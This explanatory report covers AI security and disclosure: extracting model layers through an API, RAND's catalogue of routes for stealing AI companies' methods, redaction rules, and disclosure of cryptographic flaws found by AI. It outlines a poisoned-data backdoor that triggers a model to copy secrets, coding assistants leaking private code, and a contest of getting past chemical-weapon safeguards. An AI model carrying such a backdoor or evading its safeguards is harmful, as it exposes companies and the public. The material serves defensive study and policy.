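An attacker can sometimes learn an undisclosed fact about a model by using the product, without needing a leak. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used ordinary customer access to recover the final layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, up to certain mathematical symmetries. This cost less than $20 and confirmed the models' hidden dimensions, the number of values a model uses internally to represent each token, as 1,024 and 2,048.

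Carlini and colleagues also found the exact hidden dimension of gpt-3.5-turbo, a more important product, and estimated that recovering its whole final layer would cost less than $2,000. That layer consists of weights, so the attack goes beyond non-weight information, but one layer cannot run as a model. The hidden dimension gives a clue to a model's size and running cost, but not to how the company trained it.

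After Carlini and colleagues warned them, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. OpenAI also asked the researchers not to publish the figure for gpt-3.5-turbo, and they agreed. A few days after the paper came out, Matthew Finlayson and two colleagues at the University of Southern California, who had independently developed a similar technique, published an estimate of the figure of about 4,096.

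A leaked hidden dimension would have saved anyone who already knew the technique between a few dollars and a few thousand, so the leak would have added very little risk. Inventing the technique was the hard part, but two groups did so at about the same time, which suggests that other capable researchers could have too. The result does not extend to everything a company keeps private. Both groups measured a property of the model's outputs, and a customer cannot query an unreleased model or find the date of a retreat in a model's outputs. The interfaces have also changed since 2024, so the old prices are weak evidence of what an outsider could learn from a current model.

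### An experiment that is missing

Nearly all of these tests vary what an agent is told about a piece of software, and none varies what an attacker knows about a frontier model's existence or abilities. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) comes a little closer, because some of its tasks vary how much the agent is told about the layout of the network it is trying to move through. That resembles a leak about where a company runs its model, though the agent is still given its target.

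News of a model's existence or abilities would mainly affect which target an attacker chooses and whether they attack at all. An experiment cannot measure that effect if its agent has already been told to attack a particular target. A better experiment would let attackers choose how to spend a limited budget.

Researchers could build ten mock AI companies on an isolated network, each with a website, a staff directory and several servers. One would have a harmless stand-in for an unreleased model behind a login page. AI agents would receive a fixed budget and instructions to obtain the most valuable thing they could find at any of the companies. The researchers would assign each agent at random to one of five briefings:

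- only the companies' public websites
- the websites and a statement that one named company has an unreleased model
- the same, with a description of the model's abilities
- the same, with the company's server names and a list of partners who have access
- the websites and some irrelevant facts about the named company, of about the same length as the longest briefing

The last briefing is a control. It would show whether agents attack a company simply because the briefing mentions it. The researchers would record how much of its budget each agent spent on the company with the model, and whether it reached the stand-in. An agent with no preference would spend about 10% of its budget there. The effect of a briefing on success would be

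effect = P(reaches the model | briefing) − P(reaches the model | websites only).

The experiment would need many runs. Suppose 20% of agents reach the model with only the websites, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 30% at the usual 5% significance level. The number of runs for each briefing would be about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 290.

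Five briefings would take 1,450 runs. Wang, Guo and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 cost about $147 per task on ExploitGym, and at that price the experiment would cost about $213,000. A large AI company or a government institute could afford this. Professional human testers would cost far more, so researchers could probably use them only in a smaller version that checks whether people respond to the briefings as agents do. Researchers should vary which mock company holds the model, so that the results do not depend on one company's particular weaknesses.

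The same experiment could measure how much defenders benefit from learning what leaked. In half of the runs, an agent defending the company would learn what the briefing revealed and have time to rename servers or replace credentials. If attackers then did no better than with the websites alone, a company could limit the damage from such a leak by responding quickly.

A separate, cheaper test could measure the effect of knowing that something is possible. Researchers would collect difficult but harmless mathematics problems that somebody had solved without publishing the answer. They would tell only half of the agents that a solution exists, then compare how long each group kept trying and how many succeeded. This test would supply the comparison missing when Anthropic's researcher encouraged Mythos Preview to attack AES.

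Neither experiment could reproduce how a government decides what to steal. An intelligence service has its own sources, can wait for years, and can recruit an employee instead of guessing an address. Even if a briefing made no difference to AI agents, it might still persuade an official to open a new operation. The best available evidence on that possibility is the judgement of people who have run such operations or defended companies against them.

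## Expert judgement on how secrets leak and how to protect them

In May 2025, experts at a RAND workshop in San Francisco judged how attackers might obtain an AI company's methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published the results in July 2026, along with a description of the protection a company would need against five classes of attacker. They call this the first systematic roadmap for protecting algorithmic insights.

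### What counts as an insight

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use "algorithmic insight" for both an idea that makes AI systems materially better, cheaper or easier to deploy and the code that implements it. The definition excludes weights, raw training data and chips. It also excludes public knowledge, unless a company has built it into something proprietary.

They divide insights into three classes, according to when developers use them:

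- **Training-time insights** improve the main stage of training. Examples are the transformer (the architecture behind modern language models), better ways to clean training data, and scaling laws, which predict how much a model will improve with more data and computing power.
- **Post-training insights** improve a model after that stage, usually at low cost. Reinforcement learning from human feedback belongs here.
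- **Inference and deployment insights** make a finished model faster, cheaper or more capable in use. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model drafts text and a large one checks it, which is quicker than having the large model write everything.

Such insights can be very valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a company that missed two years of progress would need about eight times as much computing power as its rivals to train an equally good model. But researchers published many of those improvements, so a thief today would gain only what a company has kept secret.

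How hard an insight is to protect depends partly on its size. An employee can memorise a trick that takes three sentences to explain, but not a training system with tens of thousands of lines of code. The difficulty also depends on how many people need access to the insight and where it is held, since copying a file takes different methods from questioning an engineer. Techniques that outsiders can work out from a product's behaviour are harder to protect than a subtle change to training, which may leave no visible trace.

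Transferability and shelf life affect how much a thief would want an insight. A technique that works on any language model is worth more than one that suits a single type of chip, and a technique that rivals will discover next month is worth little. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong correlation between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend.

### How RAND gathered the judgements

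Twenty experts took part, ten in person over two days and ten in their own time. Before the workshop, participants filled in worksheets on how feasible each attack route was and how well various security measures worked. The researchers also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each. The panel included four security engineers, four heads of security, three specialists in hardware security and three in human intelligence (getting secrets from people). Only one participant had expertise in AI research and only one in AI safety.

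The experts rated each route for attackers at each of five levels of operational capacity, a scale RAND created for its 2024 report on protecting model weights.

| Level | People and time | Budget for one operation | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise, for several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One capable professional, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual hackers, and skilled groups making low-priority attacks |
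| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, for several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders |
| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills, for a year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, for several years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations |

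Insiders have far less money than the other attackers at OC3, but they already have access. RAND grouped them together because defending against either kind of attacker takes about the same investment. The leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, so an AI company could face one without being a state's top target.

The researchers then calculated "gap scores", which compare how capable an attacker is with how strong the protection is. They do not give the exact formula, but a simple version would be

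gap = feasibility of the attack − strength of the protection,

with both on a scale of 1 to 5. Suppose the experts rate bribery at 4 for a criminal syndicate and the proposed protection at 2. The gap is 2, so the protection is too weak. If they rate the protection at 5, the gap is −1, and the company may be spending more than it needs to. The researchers used these scores to adjust the measures at each security level, and then asked for comments from the participants and from attendees of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

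Outsiders cannot check the ratings. One chapter describes them as answers on a two-point scale, later converted to five points, and another describes them as scores from 1 to 5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues refer readers to an appendix for the full scores, but the appendix does not contain them. Readers therefore learn which routes worried the experts most, but not how much more those routes worried them than others did, or how much the experts disagreed about a particular route.

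### Forty-four ways to steal an idea

The study lists 44 routes in nine categories. A real operation would usually combine several of them.

| Category | Number of routes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 3 | Exploiting a flaw in software that the company has not updated |
| Compromising credentials | 3 | Tricking an employee into revealing a password |
| Undermining access controls | 2 | Breaking the encryption that protects a system |
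| Bypassing access controls | 2 | Finding a database that somebody left open by mistake |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Getting restricted code from an AI coding assistant |
| Human intelligence | 7 | Bribing an employee |
| Unexpected access to data or networks | 9 | Photographing a whiteboard through a window |
| Physical access | 9 | Stealing a laptop from a hotel room |
| Supply chain | 4 | Hiding malicious code in a package that the company uses |

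Thirty-eight of these routes come from the 2024 report on weights, and the other six are specific to insights. Five of the six exist because people can see, hear or remember an insight: drawing information out of employees in conversation, learning from former employees, surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. In the sixth, an attacker poisons a model's training data so that the model behaves normally until a trigger makes it copy secrets to a less secure place.

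Reading over someone's shoulder is a plausible way to steal secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment at 46 companies in eight countries, in which hired testers captured sensitive information by sight in 91% of attempts. Almost half of the attempts took less than 15 minutes. The experiment did not test AI companies specifically, and the testers may have captured information much less valuable than a training method.

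The experts considered human intelligence the most serious threat. AI researchers are used to discussing their work openly and may not realise which details are secret. A spy can pose as an interested colleague at a conference dinner and steer the conversation towards a technical problem, and the researcher may never notice. Former employees pose a similar risk because they remember what they learned at the company.

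*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, ranks insiders among the most significant risks and warns that one insider could steal years of research in minutes. It also describes impostors who get remote IT jobs with stolen identities and AI-generated images. Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*).

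This agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than it looks because the experts draw on some of the same cases. For instance, *AI Security Priorities* cites both RAND's 2024 report and the conviction of the former Google engineer. Helen Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, gave the Senate a more qualified view. Toner listed intrusions and insiders among the ways Chinese companies could obtain algorithmic secrets, but called Chinese AI researchers "genuinely innovative" and warned against basing policy on the assumption that their progress comes solely from theft.

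The experts judged several routes feasible even for an OC1 amateur, including exposed credentials, misconfigured systems, social engineering (tricking staff into helping), former employees and compromised software packages. These routes require little skill because they rely mainly on the defender's mistakes. Ten months after the workshop, Anthropic's misconfigured blog system exposed the Mythos drafts to anyone who looked. This supports the experts' judgement about misconfiguration, but one case is little evidence about the other routes. The feasibility ratings also do not measure how often attackers try each route.

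AI tools can also leak secrets. A coding assistant with access to all of a company's code may suggest a passage to someone who is not allowed to see it. In 2025 researchers demonstrated a flaw in GitHub Copilot Chat that let attackers extract source code and credentials from private repositories. Fortune (2026) described the same problem for intelligence agencies, where restricting each secret to the analysts who need it does little good if every analyst has an assistant that can access all the secrets. The risk has probably grown since the workshop, because companies now give AI agents wide access to code so that the agents can do more of the work.

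### Five levels of protection

RAND proposes five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5. Each includes all the measures of the levels below it and of the matching weight security level (WSL). A company may choose different levels for different secrets, for example WSL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its insights.

**ISL1** is meant to stop amateurs. The company keeps internal test models off the public internet or behind a strong login, installs software that detects intrusions, and disables macros, which are small programs in office documents that criminals use to spread malware. Most companies that care about security probably do much of this already.

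**ISL2** should stop most professional hackers who are looking for an easy target. A company at this level encrypts every device that holds insights, shares sensitive research only with the teams that need it, and promptly cuts off departing employees' access. The hacker who got into OpenAI's internal forum in 2023 would probably have learned less if sensitive research had been shared only with the teams that needed it.

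**ISL3** is meant to protect against criminal syndicates and insiders. The company bans personal devices from AI research, limits copying and screen capture, and monitors staff accounts for unusual behaviour. These measures would have made it harder for Linwei Ding to take Google's documents. Employees start to notice the restrictions at this level.

**ISL4** is meant to protect against most operations by leading state agencies. The company disconnects its most sensitive production systems from the internet, requires two people to approve access to the most sensitive insights, and restricts international travel. It may also set "canary traps" by giving different recipients slightly different versions of a document, so that it can trace a leaked copy to its source. Biometric checks at the door would also have made it harder for Ding to hide his absence.

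**ISL5** is meant to stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. People work on the most sensitive insights only in isolated, shielded buildings, and only with a government security clearance or an equivalent. Remote work is forbidden, and staff may have to live on site. Even so, RAND says only that ISL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations, whereas it uses the word "likely" for the lower levels.

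The upper security levels take years to prepare and may be impossible to reach without government help. *AI Security Priorities* argues that the commercial background checks most technology companies use are inadequate against foreign intelligence services, and proposes extending security clearances, or something like them, to AI companies. RAND's version of ISL5 limits access to people cleared by one country and rules out routine sharing with foreign staff, so a company that adopted it would have to keep its best ideas from some of its researchers.

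### Compartmentalisation and its cost

The experts agreed that the basis for protecting insights is compartmentalisation, which means dividing secrets into parts and giving each person access only to the parts they need. An intruder or a disloyal employee then gets only some of the secrets.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate compartmentalization with an imaginary company that has found a cheaper way to train models. A researcher who selects training data needs to know how the method depends on that data. Without compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At ISL2, the head of the training team sends a summary instead. At ISL3, each compartment also has a codeword that reveals nothing about its contents, and the company's systems log the summary's transfer.

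At ISL4, two people must approve the transfer. Each compartment has its own encryption keys, so an intruder who controls every server in the data team's compartment still cannot read the training team's files. At ISL5, the researcher does not know who works on the training method. The request goes through an administrator, and staff carry the answer between buildings on a storage device. A spy agency would have to mount a separate operation against each compartment.

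Limiting what each researcher can see slows research down. AI researchers often combine ideas from different areas, and someone who sees only the data may miss a connection that would be obvious if they also knew the training method. They may also repeat an experiment another team has already tried.

The experts disagreed most about measures that would significantly harm productivity, collaboration and company culture. In general, neither side denied the threat or these harms, but they differed over whether the protection was worth it for a particular company. That depends on how valuable the company's insights are, which the study does not try to estimate.

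The experts also disagreed about physical security. Some from ordinary cybersecurity questioned the need for soundproof rooms and buildings shielded against radio signals. Most from the intelligence world thought such measures essential against states. They may know of operations that others don't, or they may be recommending the precautions they are used to. Outsiders cannot tell which without public data on how often states spy on companies in the ways these measures are meant to prevent. The experts largely agreed, however, about the measures at ISL1 and ISL2.

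### An invented secret

Suppose a company discovers that showing a model its training data in a certain order cuts the cost of training by 30%. The secret exists in 300 lines of code, a five-page memo and the memories of 20 employees.

By RAND's criteria, this insight is hard to protect because it is small, exists in three media, and is accessible to 20 people. Its one advantage is low observability, since customers cannot work out the order from the model's answers. A rival would value it highly because it works for any language model and might take others 18 months to discover.

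Each form of the secret is vulnerable to different attackers. An amateur could find the memo if somebody accidentally made it public. A criminal group could steal a login, copy the code and sell it. An intelligence service could invite one of the 20 to speak at a conference and ask questions over dinner. At ISL2 the company would restrict the code and the memo to the people who need them and train those people to recognise such an approach. At ISL3 it would also block attempts to copy either file to a personal account. Even then, an employee who understands the method could explain it to somebody else.

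Suppose that in one year the code has a 2% chance of leaking, the memo 3% and each of the 20 people 0.25%, and that these chances are independent. The chance that the secret gets out is

1 − 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.9975^20 ≈ 9.6%.

If the company made the code perfectly secure, the total would fall only to 7.7%. If it instead limited the secret to five people from the start, the total would fall to about 6.1%, even with no better protection for the code or the memo. The true figure would probably be lower still, since fewer people would have access to the files.

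If a leak would cost the company $200 million, cutting the annual chance of one by 3.5 percentage points saves an expected $7 million a year. Keeping the other 15 people out is not worthwhile if they would have used the secret to produce improvements worth more than that. A method that only a few specialists can improve is therefore a better candidate for a strict compartment than one that helps everyone in the company do their work.

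### What the study leaves out

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe what a company would need to protect a given secret from a given attacker, and leave the company to decide which secrets warrant that protection. They do not estimate the harm that stealing any particular insight would cause. They also do not rank the measures within each level, so a company that can afford only half of the ISL3 measures gets little guidance on which to choose.

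The panel had only twenty people, and its composition matters because the experts' views partly followed their professions. If more of them had intelligence backgrounds, the panel might have put more weight on physical security. Only one was an expert in AI research, although researchers would bear most of the burden of the upper levels and are probably the best judges of how much those levels would slow them down.

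The judgements also predate the leaks of 2026 and much of the recent progress in AI hacking. RAND defines OC1 partly by what a person with limited skills can do in a few days with $1,000. That person can now pay for a capable AI agent. On CVE-Bench, the best agent system hardly needed a description of a flaw to exploit it. Some technical routes may therefore be open to weaker attackers than the experts assumed in 2025. Human intelligence operations have probably changed less, because an AI agent can write a persuasive message but cannot befriend a researcher at a conference.

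The study covers techniques that improve AI systems, so it leaves out most other non-weight information, such as a model's existence, test scores and launch date. RAND's six properties still help to describe this information. A launch date, for example, is a tiny piece of information with a short shelf life, and many people need to know it. Some of the protective measures also apply, such as canary traps and sharing only with those who need to know. But strict compartments would be hard to maintain around a launch, because the press office, the sales team and outside partners all have to prepare for it.

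RAND also did not ask its experts whether news of a powerful unreleased model would lead an intelligence service to start an operation. They rated how an attacker could steal a secret after deciding to try.

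## How developers and laws decide what to publish

Developers judge the security risk of disclosure whenever they mention an unreleased model in public or remove a passage from a safety report. They know better than any outsider what the passage would reveal, so their decisions are useful evidence of how serious they think the risk is. But this evidence is biased, because a company may also remove a passage to protect its trade secrets or reputation, and may announce a powerful model to impress investors.

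Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which marks the passages it removes and has shown some of them to outside reviewers.

### Anthropic's redaction rules

In May 2025 Anthropic published its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report*, a redacted report on the safeguards meant to stop its models from helping people make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic said it left out material that was proprietary, could help attackers, or consisted of preliminary analyses that were still changing.

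The last reason is the easiest to abuse. An unfinished analysis is not dangerous in itself, and a company could call an unwelcome result preliminary indefinitely. Anthropic's later lists of reasons omit this one.

The public version still revealed much about how well the safeguards worked. In one contest, participants tried to get past an earlier version of the safeguards on eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 who succeeded on the first question, only four succeeded on all eight, and Anthropic estimated that each of them needed at least 33 hours. An attacker can learn from these figures that the safeguards can fail and roughly how long it takes to get past them, but not how to do it. Attackers with only a few hours to spend would have reason to give up.

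Before publishing a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, Anthropic (2025) removed text that would directly increase the risk of misuse. It removed commercially sensitive text only if the commercial harm from publishing it outweighed the public benefit.

The current rules are in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026. Anthropic undertakes to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and lists four reasons for removing material from it:

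- to comply with the law or a contract
- to protect intellectual property, including technical details of models and training methods
- to protect public safety, by withholding information that someone could use to cause harm
- to protect people's privacy

The list of reasons for redaction is not exhaustive, so Anthropic could remove something for another reason without breaking its policy. But it must disclose that each redaction exists, and it aims to justify each one briefly.

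At least 200 employees see the full report, and any of them can object if the public version is misleading. This is a useful check, but any of them could also leak the full report. The earlier invented example of a training secret assumed that each person who knew it had a 0.25% chance of leaking it in a year. At that rate, the chance that at least one of 200 people leaks the report within a year is 1 − 0.9975^200, or about 39%.

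Anthropic must obtain an outside review only if a report is "significantly redacted" and covers a "highly capable" model. A report is significantly redacted if someone who reads only the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with its conclusions. A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research seems to be doubling the pace of AI progress. Anthropic decides whether a report meets these conditions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can also request a review.

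### What the August 2026 report withheld

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic published a Risk Report disclosing an unreleased model it calls Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the model appeared more powerful than Mythos. According to The Next Web, it scored about 1.5 points higher than Mythos 5 on Anthropic's own capability index, with a wide margin of error.

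This disclosure is what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, because a foreign intelligence service now knows that Anthropic has a model better than its best product. Anthropic evidently thought the risk acceptable, although its policy may have left it little choice, since a Risk Report has to cover any internal model that could pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones.

Anthropic removed its account of one incident entirely from a report, but the public knows the incident may have been important because Claude reviewed the draft. Anthropic gave the reviewer, an instance of Mythos 5, access to internal documents, Slack channels and code, and asked whether the report misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything. After 24 minutes, the model judged the section it reviewed largely faithful. But it considered the missing incident among the most informative about whether Anthropic's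 models behave as intended, and argued that the company could have described it in general terms.

Such a version of the report might describe the kind of thing the model did and how staff noticed it, without identifying the system involved. Outsiders cannot tell whether that was possible here. Claude is also an odd choice of reviewer, since Anthropic trains it and decided whether to publish its review. But Claude could compare the report with internal records, which few human outsiders have been able to do. Anthropic published the criticism and called it fair.

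An earlier redaction hid even the subject of an appendix. The contents page of Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) replaces the appendix's title with a note that it is redacted.

The August report also disclosed facts that Anthropic had good reason to find embarrassing. For eleven months, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on its models' exchanges with the contractors who rated them, about 133 million in total. The same fault kept the system from logging the dangerous exchanges. Anthropic had fixed the fault in April, so attackers could no longer exploit it when the report described it. Anthropic also corrected its February report, raising its rating of the risk its models posed at that time from "very low" to "low".

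### How an outsider checks a redaction

METR, a research organisation that tests frontier AI models, has read some of the text that Anthropic has redacted. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assessed a report on Claude Opus 4.6 from which Anthropic had removed five passages.

Anthropic sent METR the full text of the report on 11 February 2026, with the proposed redactions marked. METR asked more than two dozen questions, sent back a draft review two weeks later and received a revised report on 3 March. The reviewers considered what Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were right and whether it had fairly balanced those reasons against the public's interest in transparency. They also checked whether the removed text affected any of their disagreements with the report.

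Anthropic had removed four passages to protect intellectual property and a fifth for public safety. METR found that one of the first four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and it thought the fifth should be labeled "public safety and operational security". It concluded that publishing any of the five would have had some downside for Anthropic without adding much to the public's understanding of the risk, but that Anthropic could have released part of one passage with fairly little downside.

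Four of the five redactions protected Anthropic's business, and one was mainly about security. Five passages are a small sample, but they show that redacted text is not necessarily dangerous.

The review also improved the report. After Anthropic revised it, METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. METR (2026) still recommends reading its review of the first version, because that review describes the report as Anthropic originally sent it.

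METR judged only the redactions that Anthropic had marked. It did not assess whether the report should have included other information Anthropic had shared privately, although several of METR's conclusions depend on that information. For example, Anthropic told METR that a test of whether the model could secretly carry out a side task had methodological problems, and that the published score was probably too high. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected problems.

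A second review, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), found a more serious omission in a part of the February report with no marked redactions. Anthropic's main evidence there was a survey of 16 employees, but it had not published most of the survey. It reported that none of the 16 believed Opus 4.6 met the company's threshold, roughly the ability to replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

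Five of the 16 had initially given answers that suggested otherwise, and Anthropic had followed up with them. METR learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR wrote in the original version of this review that Anthropic had miscounted this missing response as a negative one. METR had no particular reason to suspect that Anthropic had pressed the others to change their answers, but it could not check because it saw only summaries of the follow-ups.

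Anthropic had summarised the evidence instead of blacking it out, so a rule about redactions would not have caught this error. METR agreed with the report that the risk was very low, but only because it had other evidence. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report alone.

METR was also not fully independent. It had signed a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could veto publication of both reviews. Anthropic did not use the veto, although METR reworded one minor point in the first review to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. Anthropic's current policy promises reviewers more freedom. They may publish anything that isn't confidential, including criticism of the company.

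### Redaction in California, New York and the European Union

Anthropic wrote its own redaction rules and can change them. Three public sets of rules also cover redaction, and they differ most in who sees the unredacted text.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and all frontier developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. A developer may redact information from these documents when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as it can without revealing what it is protecting, and keep the redacted information for five years.

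The California law does not require the developer to send the full text to anyone. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries are exempt from public records requests, so officials learn things the public does not. However, a summary can leave out as much as a redacted report.

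The New York legislature went further in the RAISE Act, which it passed in June 2025. That version let developers redact a safety protocol to protect public safety, trade secrets or privacy, or to withhold legally controlled information. But the attorney general and the state's homeland security division could demand a copy with only the redactions that federal law required. The governor then negotiated amendments that aligned much of the act with California's law. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers can probably use much the same redacted documents in both states.

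In the EU, companies that sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would undermine their safety or security measures. The European Commission's AI Office receives the full documents, apart from redactions that national security laws require.

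| Rules | Permitted reasons | Duty to explain redactions | Duty to keep the full text | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Character and reason, as far as secrecy allows | Five years | Nobody automatically |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Public safety, trade secrets, privacy, legally controlled information | None stated | While the model is in use, plus five years | State officials, on request |
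| EU Code of Practice | Effectiveness of safety and security measures, commercial sensitivity | None to the public | Ten years after the model goes on the market | The AI Office |

The EU's approach is better for accountability because someone outside the company can always compare the published version with the full one. It also creates another copy that spies could steal, held in an office with several companies' secrets. California's approach avoids that problem, but its requirement that companies keep the full text is useful only if an investigator eventually asks for it.

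### Three disclosures of weaknesses found by AI

Three times in 2026, Anthropic faced a harder decision about what to publish because its models had found weaknesses that attackers could use, and it chose a different solution each time.

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, most of the software flaws the model had found were still unfixed. Anthropic published cryptographic hashes of documents describing some of them and promised to reveal the details once fixes were available.

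A hash function turns any file into a short string of characters, called a hash. The same file always produces the same hash, but changing the file even slightly produces a very different one. With SHA-256, a common hash function, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to reconstruct a file from its hash or to find two files with the same hash.

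A company can use this to commit itself to a document without showing it to anyone. It writes a report m, chooses a long random number r and publishes

c = H(r ‖ m),

where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining the two together. After the software maker has fixed the flaw, the company publishes r and m. Anyone can then compute the hash again, and if it matches c, the company must have had that exact report when it published the hash.

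The random number stops an attacker from guessing the report's contents and checking the guess against the hash. Suppose the report contained only the names of a program and a function, chosen from 10 billion possible pairs. An attacker who could compute a billion hashes a second would try them all in ten seconds. Adding a 256-bit random number creates far too many possibilities to search. A detailed report of several pages is very hard to guess even without the random number.

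Attackers and defenders learn almost nothing about the flaw from a report's hash. The hash lets outsiders hold the company to its claim later, but until the company publishes the report, outsiders cannot tell whether it describes a real flaw or contains unrelated text. A company could also publish 100 hashes and then only the 60 reports that turned out to be right, so readers need to count the hashes whose reports remain unpublished to notice such selection.

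Developers could use the same method for redacted safety reports. If a company published a hash of the full report alongside the redacted one, an investigator could confirm years later that the company had not altered the full version. None of the three sets of rules requires this, although it would take almost no effort.

On 28 July, Anthropic published the full details of an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Digital signatures prove who sent a message and that nobody has changed it. HAWK was a candidate in a competition run by NIST, the US standards agency, to find schemes that would resist quantum computers. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES* reported that Claude worked on the attack for about 60 hours.

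The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. For example, if forging a signature should take about 2^128 steps, it would instead take about 2^64, which is 18 billion billion times fewer.

Outsiders could easily check this result. The cryptographer Matthew Green explained in *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026) that the attack ran in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone with the code could see whether it recovered keys and signed messages. Anthropic's AES result, published the same day, was harder to verify because it only made an existing attack somewhat faster. A computer can check a formal proof of such a claim, but an expert still has to check that it proves the right claim.

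Publishing the attack on HAWK helped defenders a great deal and gave attackers very little, because nobody was using HAWK to protect anything. "RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260" (PostQuantum.com, September 2026) reported that HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. If Anthropic had kept the attack secret, NIST might have made HAWK a standard, and replacing it after millions of devices had adopted it would have been slow and expensive. Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought there "could not be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis", because the world is still choosing its new algorithms.

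Anthropic and OpenAI withheld the algorithms, methods and exact dates of discovery from their 5 December warning about cryptography already in use. Both companies also restricted access to the findings and strengthened the safeguards that keep their models from developing new attacks of this kind.

The US government spoke first, but its statements were unclear. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) describes two notices of 2 December. In one, three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), reported no immediate and widespread threat. In the other, the NSA alone called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) wrote in *The world is not ending* that a week of conflicting warnings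 had unsettled markets.

Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, blamed the lack of detail for increasingly dire speculation. Some people feared that banks and large parts of the internet would be vulnerable within days or weeks. Others may have confused the nonpublic research with separate papers in which Anthropic reported theoretical weaknesses in two post-quantum algorithms. Defenders were being urged to adopt algorithms of this kind, and anyone who mixed up the two could have decided there was no point in switching to them. The companies clarified that the findings were unrelated, but not until three days after the government's warning.

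Attackers learned from the announcement that there was something to find and that two companies had found it separately, which suggests that a third could too. The official advice also narrowed the search, because moving to post-quantum standards only helps if the weakness is in something they replace. According to Green, they mainly replace RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. Bloomingbit (December 2026), in "FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048...", relayed a further clue from the Financial Times. An attacker would still have to make the mathematical discovery.

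Defenders learned what to do but not which of their systems to fix first. Not knowing the order matters little to a company that can replace all its old cryptography within months, but one that needs years has to set priorities.

The announcement was probably still worthwhile. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker has a 5% chance each month of finding the weakness, and that defenders who hear no warning take 36 months to replace the old cryptography. The attacker's chance of finding it in time is

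1 − 0.95^36 ≈ 84%.

Now suppose the announcement raises the attacker's chance to 8% a month but persuades defenders to finish in 12 months. The attacker's chance falls to

1 − 0.92^12 ≈ 63%.

With these figures, the announcement helps if the attacker's monthly chance stays below about 14%. The benefit is smaller for messages a spy has already recorded, because replacing the cryptography later does not protect them.

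Very few people could check the December claim. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed the discovery as new and valid after a briefing from the US ("UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...", December 2026). Everyone else had to trust the companies and the two governments. The joint statement didn't include a hash, which would have let the companies prove later what they had known in December.

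| Disclosure | What attackers learned | What defenders learned | How outsiders can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes of unpublished flaws, April 2026 | That Anthropic knew of more flaws | Nothing more, until the details appear | By recomputing the hash after publication |
| HAWK attack, July 2026 | How to attack a scheme nobody used | Not to adopt HAWK | By running the attack |
| Weaknesses in current cryptography, December 2026 | That weaknesses exist and AI can find them | To move to the new standards sooner | They cannot, unless a government briefs them |

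### The dispute over transparency

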